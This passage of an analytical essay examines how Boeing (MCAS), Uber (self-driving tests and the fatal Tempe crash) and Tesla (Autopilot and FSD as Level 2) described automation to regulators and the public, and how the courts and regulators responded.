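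A grand jury indicted Forkner that October. Prosecutors argued that he had concealed the redesign from the FAA and so defrauded the airlines that bought the aircraft. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud.

The case against the company lasted longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed that summer to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In May 2025 the department instead signed an agreement not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) put the agreement's cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and noted that the company could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an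 independent monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said he had no power to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some of the families appealed. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had not violated the families' rights and that the court lacked jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May, it declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing therefore has no criminal charge pending over the MAX, but the department can refile the old one if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

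### Boeing's defence

Boeing mainly argues that it did not hide MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House committee, its lawyers wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software by name and had called it new. Boeing also pointed out that it had told the FAA about the low-speed redesign several times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version operate in test flights.

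The Justice Department accepts that Boeing told the FAA staff who judge airworthiness that MCAS had expanded. Boeing did not tell the FAA's separate training group. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted an internal review of how it had certified MCAS. The review found gaps in the information from Boeing but no breach of the rules.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, defended the manual by testifying that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not every system detail. There is a reasonable safety argument for short manuals, but the reasons recorded in the 2013 minutes for playing MCAS down were cost and regulatory burden, with no mention of overloaded pilots. Boeing's lawyers answered, correctly, that the 2013 team ultimately recommended keeping the name MCAS, but the team also recommended presenting it externally as an addition to speed trim.

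Boeing blamed individuals for the November 2016 messages. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that Boeing acknowledged misconduct by its two former technical pilots when it settled.

### Was it understatement?

Describing MCAS as "an addition to speed trim" was accurate but slanted, and would be weak evidence of understatement by itself. The claim that it operated "only in high-speed turns" became an understatement in March 2016, when the software gained the ability to move the stabiliser four times as far, at almost any speed, with no command from the pilot. The FAA's training group relied on that second description when it chose Level B training.

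Whether Boeing knew is harder to settle, because the knowledge was spread across the company. Engineers and managers knew that MCAS had changed, while the technical pilots knew what the training group believed. Nobody at Boeing may have connected these facts until November 2016. After that, according to the facts Boeing admitted, two employees knew that the FAA was mistaken and did not correct it, in order to protect the training decision. Prosecutors failed to prove wire fraud against Forkner, but his acquittal did not decide what the company knew, and Boeing's admission still stands. The House committee criticized Boeing but said it was difficult to know whether the company's omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgment.

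The evidence is strongest on what Boeing gained. Its staff wrote that they wanted to avoid extra certification and training, and the company got a Level B training requirement. An accurate description of MCAS might not have led to simulator training, since the training group might only have added a page on MCAS to its report. Even that page would have mattered, because the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's software changes. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

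So the MAX probably meets all three parts of the test from November 2016 onwards. But the legal trigger was the difference between the new aircraft and the old one, and the saving was in training and certification. The description gave Boeing little protection against claims by the people harmed. Boeing paid into the victims' fund and still faced lawsuits. In one of them, a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

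## Uber's self-driving test cars

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars to customers in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. Unlike Boeing, which had left a regulator with a false picture of its software, Uber publicly argued that its cars were not autonomous enough for the law to apply. Fifteen months later one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The only person convicted was the operator Uber employed to watch the road.

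### The permit dispute

Fortune (2016) reported that California's definition covered any car with the "capability" to drive itself without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Uber replied that its cars fell outside the definition because a driver and an engineer sat in the front seats, ready to take over. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, compared the cars to Teslas with Autopilot, according to *Uber defies California, keeps self-driving cars rolling* (2016). Uber still called the cars "self-driving" in public. Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal* reports Uber's position that they were self-driving but not autonomous.

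The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rejected this reading. One of its lawyers told Levandowski the day before the launch that Uber needed a permit, and the department threatened legal action on launch day. Two days later Levandowski told reporters that Uber would "respectfully disagree", and the cars kept running. That same day two lawyers in the Attorney General's office, Neri and Tigno (2016), wrote to him that 20 other companies had obtained permits and that the state would go to court if Uber did not remove its cars. Within a week of the launch, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber stopped the service and said it was looking for another place to use them, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Uber has Removed its Self-driving Cars from San Franciscos Roads* (2016). It moved them to Arizona, which required no permit.

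As the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith explains, Uber's argument conflicts with California's law, which expressly provides for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board. If a human monitor were enough to make a car non-autonomous, that part of the law would cover nothing. Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, also distinguishes being able to drive unmonitored from being able to do so safely. A prototype may already be able to drive unmonitored, and the company puts a person in the seat because the car can't yet do so safely. Smith had criticised Uber on these grounds in 2016, and later applied the argument to Tesla.

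Still, Uber's reading had some basis. The cars did need a human monitor, and Smith himself calls the wording a "longstanding linguistic loophole". SAE's statement that supervising a prototype does not make it a driver assistance feature would have counted against Uber, but it was not yet in the edition of the standard that California's regulations cited.

A permit would have brought continuing duties. According to a later account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, California required companies to train their operators specially, test in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and report each year how often the system disengaged. It also barred them from charging passengers a fare. Getting the permit would probably have been easy, though. Emails that The Verge obtained, described in a copy of its report on TechYes,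 show that the DMV had repeatedly urged Uber to apply and had offered to speed up the process. In March 2017 Uber gave in and said it would seek a permit, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11-mile route in Tempe, Arizona. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

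The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which should have been early enough. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did next:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
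| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | First stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | First stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of someone moving steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber knew that people did this, because its operators regularly met jaywalkers and Uber trained them for such encounters.

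With 1.2 seconds left, only braking harder than the software's limit of 0.71 g could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the software to withhold braking for one second in such emergencies. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, not just to reduce its force. It therefore sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

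The Volvo had factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's braking system active, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, so that both could run together.

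### One operator and her phone

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Video shows her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records showed that her phone had streamed a television programme throughout the trip.

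She told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a messaging app for Uber staff on a work phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The case ended in a guilty plea, so no jury weighed the two accounts.

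When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, after installing a tablet that simplified the recording, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

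Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew by the month before the crash that operators were using their phones at the wheel, but Uber still put only one person in each car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

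The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil damages cases.

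### The company and the operator in court

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably misrepresented what had happened, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

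The case went back to the first office because clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. In September 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) notes that Uber had by then agreed to sell its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion.

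### Crumple zone or neglect

Much of this fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes how headlines first blamed Uber, then within days blamed the distracted driver instead. Vasquez had no say in the braking rules, the loss of the second operator or the disabling of the Volvo system. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, says the agency's finding of probable cause contradicts that analysis.

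The software also mostly did what Uber had designed it to do. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen while every part of a system works as intended, and they warn against attributing them to operator error. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes the Uber car as Level 3 and questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to react instantly. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is useless as a Level 3 request to take over. In practice, Vasquez had the job of a Level 2 driver in a car that gave her little to do.

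But Vasquez had far more control than the pilots in the earlier cases. Boeing had not yet explained MCAS to airlines when the Lion Air flight crashed, and the Air France copilots were struggling with confusing signals. Vasquez knew the phone rule and had working brakes. The NTSB found nothing blocking the view and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Research on complacency explains well why attention drifts in a dull job, but complacency is a weaker excuse for streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

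So the charge of neglect seems fair, and Vasquez was a crumple zone mainly in that Uber was not charged too. Her distraction does not explain why the company, which had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, faced no criminal case. Polk may have had good legal grounds for not charging Uber, since proving a crime against a corporation is harder than proving that one person looked away, but we can't tell from her letter.

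### Understatement in public

By the test used for Boeing, Uber's 2016 description understated its cars' autonomy. The software steered, changed lanes, overtook, and stopped at traffic lights on mapped routes without a person directing each step. The NTSB put the intended level of automation at Level 4. The description was accurate about capability, because the system could not safely do all this alone. Uber's legal argument depended on treating autonomy and capability as the same thing, so that a car that needed a monitor could not count as autonomous.

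The evidence that Uber knowingly understated its cars' autonomy is weaker than the evidence against Boeing, where two employees knew that the regulator was mistaken and said nothing. Uber clearly knew what its cars did, and the DMV had told it how the state interpreted the law. But Uber did not hide the facts relevant to the dispute, and Levandowski may have believed his interpretation. Still, Uber described the cars as "self-driving" to customers and "not autonomous" to the DMV, which suggests that it chose its words to suit the audience.

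Uber's argument in California gained it only about a week of passenger service. Uber gained more in Arizona, where it did not need to understate anything. When it began testing there, the state's only specific requirement was that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. An order issued 17 days before the crash required companies to file a statement of compliance only if they ran cars with no one on board. Uber was therefore exempt from filing when its cars carried an operator like Vasquez, however autonomous they were.

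Describing the cars as low in autonomy does not seem to have caused the test driver's conviction. Prosecutors relied on what she did in the driver's seat, and she would have been there even if the cars had been labeled accurately, because a Level 4 prototype needs a test driver too. It is also unclear whether California's permit would have prevented the crash, since its conditions allowed a single operator. Pennsylvania did not address testing with a single operator until it issued guidance in July 2018. Officials said the Tempe crash significantly influenced the guidance, which asks companies testing above 25 mph to either put a second operator in the front seat or give a lone operator enhanced training.

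## Tesla's driver assistance as a Level 2 system

In 2016, Anthony Levandowski argued that Uber's cars needed no permit, comparing them to Teslas with Autopilot. Tesla later made a similar argument to the same regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the state accepted it. Tesla told the DMV that its software was a Level 2 driver aid, the SAE category in which a person must watch the road throughout, but told customers that they were buying "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the DMV ruled that the description Tesla had given customers was misleading.

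### What Tesla told buyers and regulators

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is a more expensive package that also changes lanes and makes turns. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that from May 2021 Tesla's website said the system was designed for journeys with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That spring Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public to expect Level 5 by the end of the year.

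In letters to the DMV, Tesla described a much more limited product. The letters became public after PlainSite, which publishes legal documents, requested them from the state. Most concern City Streets, the part of FSD that handles junctions, which Tesla was then trying out with a small group of employees and customers. In November 2020 Tesla wrote that City Streets continued to "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", as Muscle Cars & Trucks reported. Tesla also warned in that letter that the driver would sometimes have to intervene without any alert. A Level 3 system must give the person notice, so this alone would have kept City Streets at Level 2.

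Tesla also listed what the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads (quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, 2021).

A month later Eric Williams, one of Tesla's lawyers, told the DMV that the final release of City Streets would still be Level 2, because Tesla did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task. He promised that Tesla would obtain any necessary permits before releasing features at Level 3 or above. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* found no contradiction with Musk's promises, because Tesla could add a more autonomous feature to the package later. That is a fair reading of the letters, but City Streets was the last upcoming feature on Tesla's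 own list for the Full Self-Driving package.

The best evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed is a redacted memo of a call on 9 March 2021, released by the California DMV (2021). Officials asked CJ Moore of Tesla to comment on Musk's Level 5 prediction from an engineering perspective. According to the memo, Moore replied that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Tesla's staff said they were "still firmly in L2", and moving to a higher level would require something like one or two million miles per driver intervention.

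### Permits, crashes and disengagements

California's testing rules, which Uber had resisted, apply to systems at Level 3 and above. Permit holders must report their disengagements and test miles each year. Claims Journal reported in January 2022 that if the DMV had treated FSD as autonomous, Tesla would also have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control. The state publishes both the annual reports and the crash reports.

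Tesla has held California's most basic permit, for testing with a person behind the wheel, for about a decade but has barely used it. CBT News counts 562 reported miles in the state since 2016, and none since 2019. Permit holders together logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). For 2020, when City Streets was already running, Tesla filed a disengagement report of zero, explaining that none of its cars had driven in autonomous mode on the state's public roads, according to The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous*.

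Tesla was nevertheless collecting much of the information that permit holders have to report. In the March 2021 call, Moore said Tesla tracked every failure of City Streets and every time the feature was switched off, recorded video of each event and categorised it. He called these events "disengagements", which is the DMV's term. By then the 824 cars in the pilot had driven more than 153,000 miles with the feature. Customers owned only 71 of the cars and Tesla employees owned the rest, which makes the programme look much like a test fleet.

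Because Tesla already had a permit, the Level 2 classification mainly let it avoid the duties that came with the permit. If the state had counted the pilot as testing, Tesla would probably have had to train its customers as test drivers and publish their disengagements. Tesla still had to report some crashes, because the federal crash-reporting order also covers Level 2 cars.

The Level 2 label also has a disadvantage for Tesla. California requires companies to get a series of permits before they can carry passengers without a driver, and the miles they log are central to that process. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* describes proposed rules under which a company would need 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it could apply to test without one. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has logged more than 13 million. Tesla's customers have driven a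 great many miles with FSD in the state, but those miles don't count toward the permits.

### Smith's argument for applying the testing rules

In 2021, Bryant Walker Smith, who had criticised Uber in 2016, agreed with Tesla that FSD is Level 2 "functionally", meaning that the developer assumes the system currently needs an attentive driver. But he also gave it an "aspirational" level, which is what the developer hopes it will become. Tesla states that goal in the name Full Self-Driving and uses the word "beta" to tell customers it hasn't reached it. In Smith's view, this goal brings FSD under California's testing rules, as it did Uber's prototypes.

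California's law allows the driver in a test to be an employee, a contractor or another person "designated by the manufacturer", so Tesla's beta users could count as test drivers even though they were customers. Tesla chose them, warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at once. Musk explained that Tesla could not test every hardware configuration in-house, "hence public beta". Smith concluded that Tesla was testing an automated driving system on public roads, and that the state should hold it to the same rules as everyone else.

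In 2016 Smith had left Autopilot out of his criticism of Uber. Tesla did not call its cars self-driving then, and its customers were driving to get somewhere, whereas Uber's test cars were on the road to develop the technology. By 2021, he thought Tesla had also put FSD in a select group of its cars to develop the technology.

In December 2021 Gonzalez, chair of the state senate's transportation committee, wrote to the DMV to ask whether Tesla's FSD trials endangered the public (*Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*, 2021). The next month the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether FSD fell under its autonomous vehicle rules, citing recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, open federal investigations and the opinions of other experts. Four years later state officials were still treating FSD as Level 2.

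Smith's argument fits the 2020 and 2021 pilot better than the present product. Tesla now sells FSD to anyone who pays the subscription, and it is difficult to call all those customers designated test drivers. But accepting that objection would have the odd result that a company could avoid the testing rules by making its test bigger.

SAE bases its levels on design intent, so the argument also depends on which account of Tesla's intent the DMV believed. Musk was promising full autonomy, while Tesla's lawyer had written that City Streets would remain driver assistance.

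### The case that Level 2 is simply accurate

The best defence of Tesla's Level 2 label is that nearly everyone who has examined the system agrees with it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calls FSD a "partial automation system" in a letter for its investigation of the software. Smith accepts the label as a description of what the system does now. The DMV found in 2025 that cars with these features cannot operate as autonomous vehicles. Unlike the FAA's training group in the MCAS case, the agencies that classify FSD can watch it drive, and they have seen Tesla's crash reports.

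The software's record also supports the Level 2 label. In 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Teslas using FSD had run red lights and driven against traffic. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agency initially identified six crashes at red lights, four of which caused injuries. Osmonbekov also reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. Fourteen crashes is a small number, and the two rates may not count the same kinds of collision, but these figures don't suggest that people can safely stop watching the system.

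There is also a safety argument for classifying FSD as Level 2. A carmaker that classified it as Level 3 today would be telling customers that they no longer have to watch the road. Unlike the modest description of MCAS, which kept pilots from learning something they needed to know, the Level 2 classification gives drivers the most important fact about FSD, which is that they must supervise it.

It is unclear how long the driver assistance label can stay accurate. SAE sets no numerical threshold, so the bar of one or two million miles per intervention was Tesla's own. Tesla also told a California regulator, in reply comments, that a driver using FSD is seven times less likely to have an accident. That figure describes a person and the software working together, so it does not show that the software could drive safely alone. But a company that kept to its own bar could still call the system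 driver assistance well after it drove better than most people.

### The last second before a crash

A Level 2 label makes the driver responsible for whatever the software misses. NHTSA conducted a long investigation into whether drivers could meet that responsibility. It began after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly struck police cars, fire engines and other vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident.

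In the 16 such crashes that NHTSA (2022) analysed, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. The person formally became the driver too late to have a real chance of preventing the collision. NHTSA did not suggest that Tesla had designed the software to disengage in order to avoid liability, and it continued to count these as Autopilot crashes.

The drivers had more than that second to react, however. Where video existed, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. Detailed data survived for 11 of the collisions, and none of those drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. But all 11 had their hands on the wheel, as the car required, and nine had received no warning to pay attention before the final minute. Tesla's system checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, but that does not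 show where they are looking.

The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. NHTSA set many of these aside because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been fully engaged, or there was too little evidence. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard in 59 of the 109 crashes for which the agency could determine this time.

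NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it paired weak checks on the driver with software that would run almost anywhere. Competitors' systems let the driver correct the steering and then resumed automatically, whereas Autosteer resisted the correction and switched off, which could discourage drivers from getting involved at all. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals used words like "assist".

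In December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot to change the software. It conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. This concession matters for the Level 2 label because constant supervision defines that level. Tesla could describe the driver's duty correctly and still sell a car that made it hard to perform.

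Prosecutors have still pursued the driver. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* links to a headline reporting that a Texas driver faced a manslaughter charge in 2026 after a Tesla in FSD mode crashed into a home. Like Rafaela Vasquez in Arizona, a driver in that position cannot use the software's role as a complete defence, since the law assumes that a person at the wheel is driving.

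### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla has usually defended lawsuits over Autopilot by blaming the driver. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that this defense worked in the first trial over a fatal crash, where the driver had been drinking. The defense worked less well when the victim was a bystander.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

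Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). She let the jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla should pay punitive damages. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. It awarded about $129 million in compensatory damages, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

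The jury therefore found McGee mostly to blame, as Tesla had argued, and the manual helped Tesla on this point. McGee was not a pure crumple zone, because he had a working brake and chose to reach for his phone. But the Level 2 label did not remove Tesla's own share of the blame, and its marketing accounted for much of the damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence-side analysis, says the court allowed punitive damages because the marketing evidence, together with testimony on design and warnings, could show that Tesla had consciously disregarded known risks. Plaintiffs' lawyers then used Tesla's promotional material in their closing argument.

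Bloom also sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations during the case. Tesla had denied to the plaintiffs that certain crash data existed, and an outside researcher then recovered it. Any argument about a system that relies on the company's logs requires someone to have access to them.

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports her view that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce object that the verdict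 would impose a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry.

Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply a state cap that limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the $200 million punitive award to about $128 million. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

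### California's ruling on the names

The DMV filed its accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. In its defence, Tesla pointed to its disclosures that drivers had to supervise. It also argued that "Full Self-Driving Capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). That second argument is hard to reconcile with the 2020 letters, in which Tesla told the same department not to expect such a change from City Streets.

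An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, ruled against Tesla that November, and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings, put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

Tesla complied in time to avoid a 30-day suspension of its California sales. It had already renamed the more advanced package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD), and on 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. It replaced the $8,000 one-time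 purchase of FSD with a $99 monthly subscription, so owners who want more than basic assistance now have to subscribe.

The ruling corrected Tesla's exaggerated claims but left the Level 2 description in place, and may have strengthened it. The DMV won by showing that these cars cannot drive themselves, so the department would find it awkward to argue next that they belong under the rules for autonomous vehicles.

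### Owners who hardly drive

Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, estimated in August 2026 that he relies on Tesla's software about 95 per cent of the time. TechSpot describes one trip on which his car passed a construction zone, climbed a steep hill and parked. In 2020 Tesla listed construction zones among the things the software could not handle, so the product has improved. Tesla has also replaced its checks for hands on the wheel with an interior camera that monitors whether the driver is looking at the road.

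Heavy use does not by itself make the label wrong, since Level 2 depends on supervision, not on how long the software drives. Evidence that owners have stopped supervising and that Tesla knows this would count against the label, but Hashimi's estimate covers only how often the software was on.

Tesla has promoted FSD to older people as a way of keeping their independence, including in a July 2026 video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family, but its support pages say that FSD cannot replace an attentive driver. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, argues that the people who would gain most from such a car are "often the ones least able to supervise one". If one of them crashes while using FSD, Tesla can still say that person was the driver.

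### Robotaxis with and without a driver

In July 2025 Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area that it called a "robotaxi". A person drives each car using FSD. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services, lets Tesla run the service under the same type of permit that a limousine company holds.

Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* (2026) quotes Pat Tsen, a senior official at the commission, as saying that because the system is Level 2, the person at the wheel is "the driver" and "not a safety driver". Waymo has to give the commission data on every trip, including mileage, idling time and incidents in which a car gets stuck, but Tesla does not. This benefits Tesla more than what it avoided at the DMV, because it applies to a commercial service that competes directly with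 companies that do report.

Tesla has defended both the exemption and the name. In a rule-making on autonomous ride-hailing, it told the commission that quarterly reports for Level 2 services would be "burdensome". Tesla (2026) said that customers must accept terms stating that the ride will use a Level 2 system, and opposed Waymo's proposal that riders give consent before each trip. It accepted some regulation, including driver training. According to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), Tesla also argued in the same filing for the right to keep using words such as "driverless" and "Robotaxi" in its marketing. The commission issued a proposed decision in the rule-making on 4 September 2026.

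In Texas, by contrast, a footnote in Tesla's filing calls the Austin service autonomous, though EVXL reads the filing as placing that service at Level 2 as well. By September 2026 Tesla was also deploying the Cybercab, an automated taxi, there and had come under federal investigation.

NHTSA expects companies with driverless vehicles to seek an exemption from federal safety standards, which are designed around conventional cars. Amazon's Zoox went through that process, but Tesla did not. Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, calling Tesla's decision "gobsmacking". The Level 2 label doesn't help Tesla in this dispute, because Level 2 requires a driver to supervise the car and these cars have nobody at the wheel. Tesla will need another reason why it did not have to apply.

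### Approval and a new name in Europe

European regulators generally have to approve a driver-assistance system before customers can use it, so Tesla could not simply choose a level and start selling. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved a more restrictive version of FSD than the American one and stressed that a car using it "is not self-driving". By October seven other EU countries had followed, and regulators from all 27 member states expected to vote on approval across the bloc.

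Tesla pressed hard for European approval of Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report that draws on hundreds of pages of Tesla's correspondence with regulators, describes the company's repeated attempts to make the Dutch review less intensive. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's own safety research, which it had sent to regulators, for Reuters. All seven said it offered no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. The sample of European miles was too small, and Tesla had used professional drivers, who know the system far better than ordinary owners do. The Dutch authority said it had assessed the system independently.

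Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla began calling the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in early October 2026. The American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla can evidently describe the product modestly to customers when a regulator's approval depends on it. The European name is consistent with how Tesla has described the product to California since 2020.

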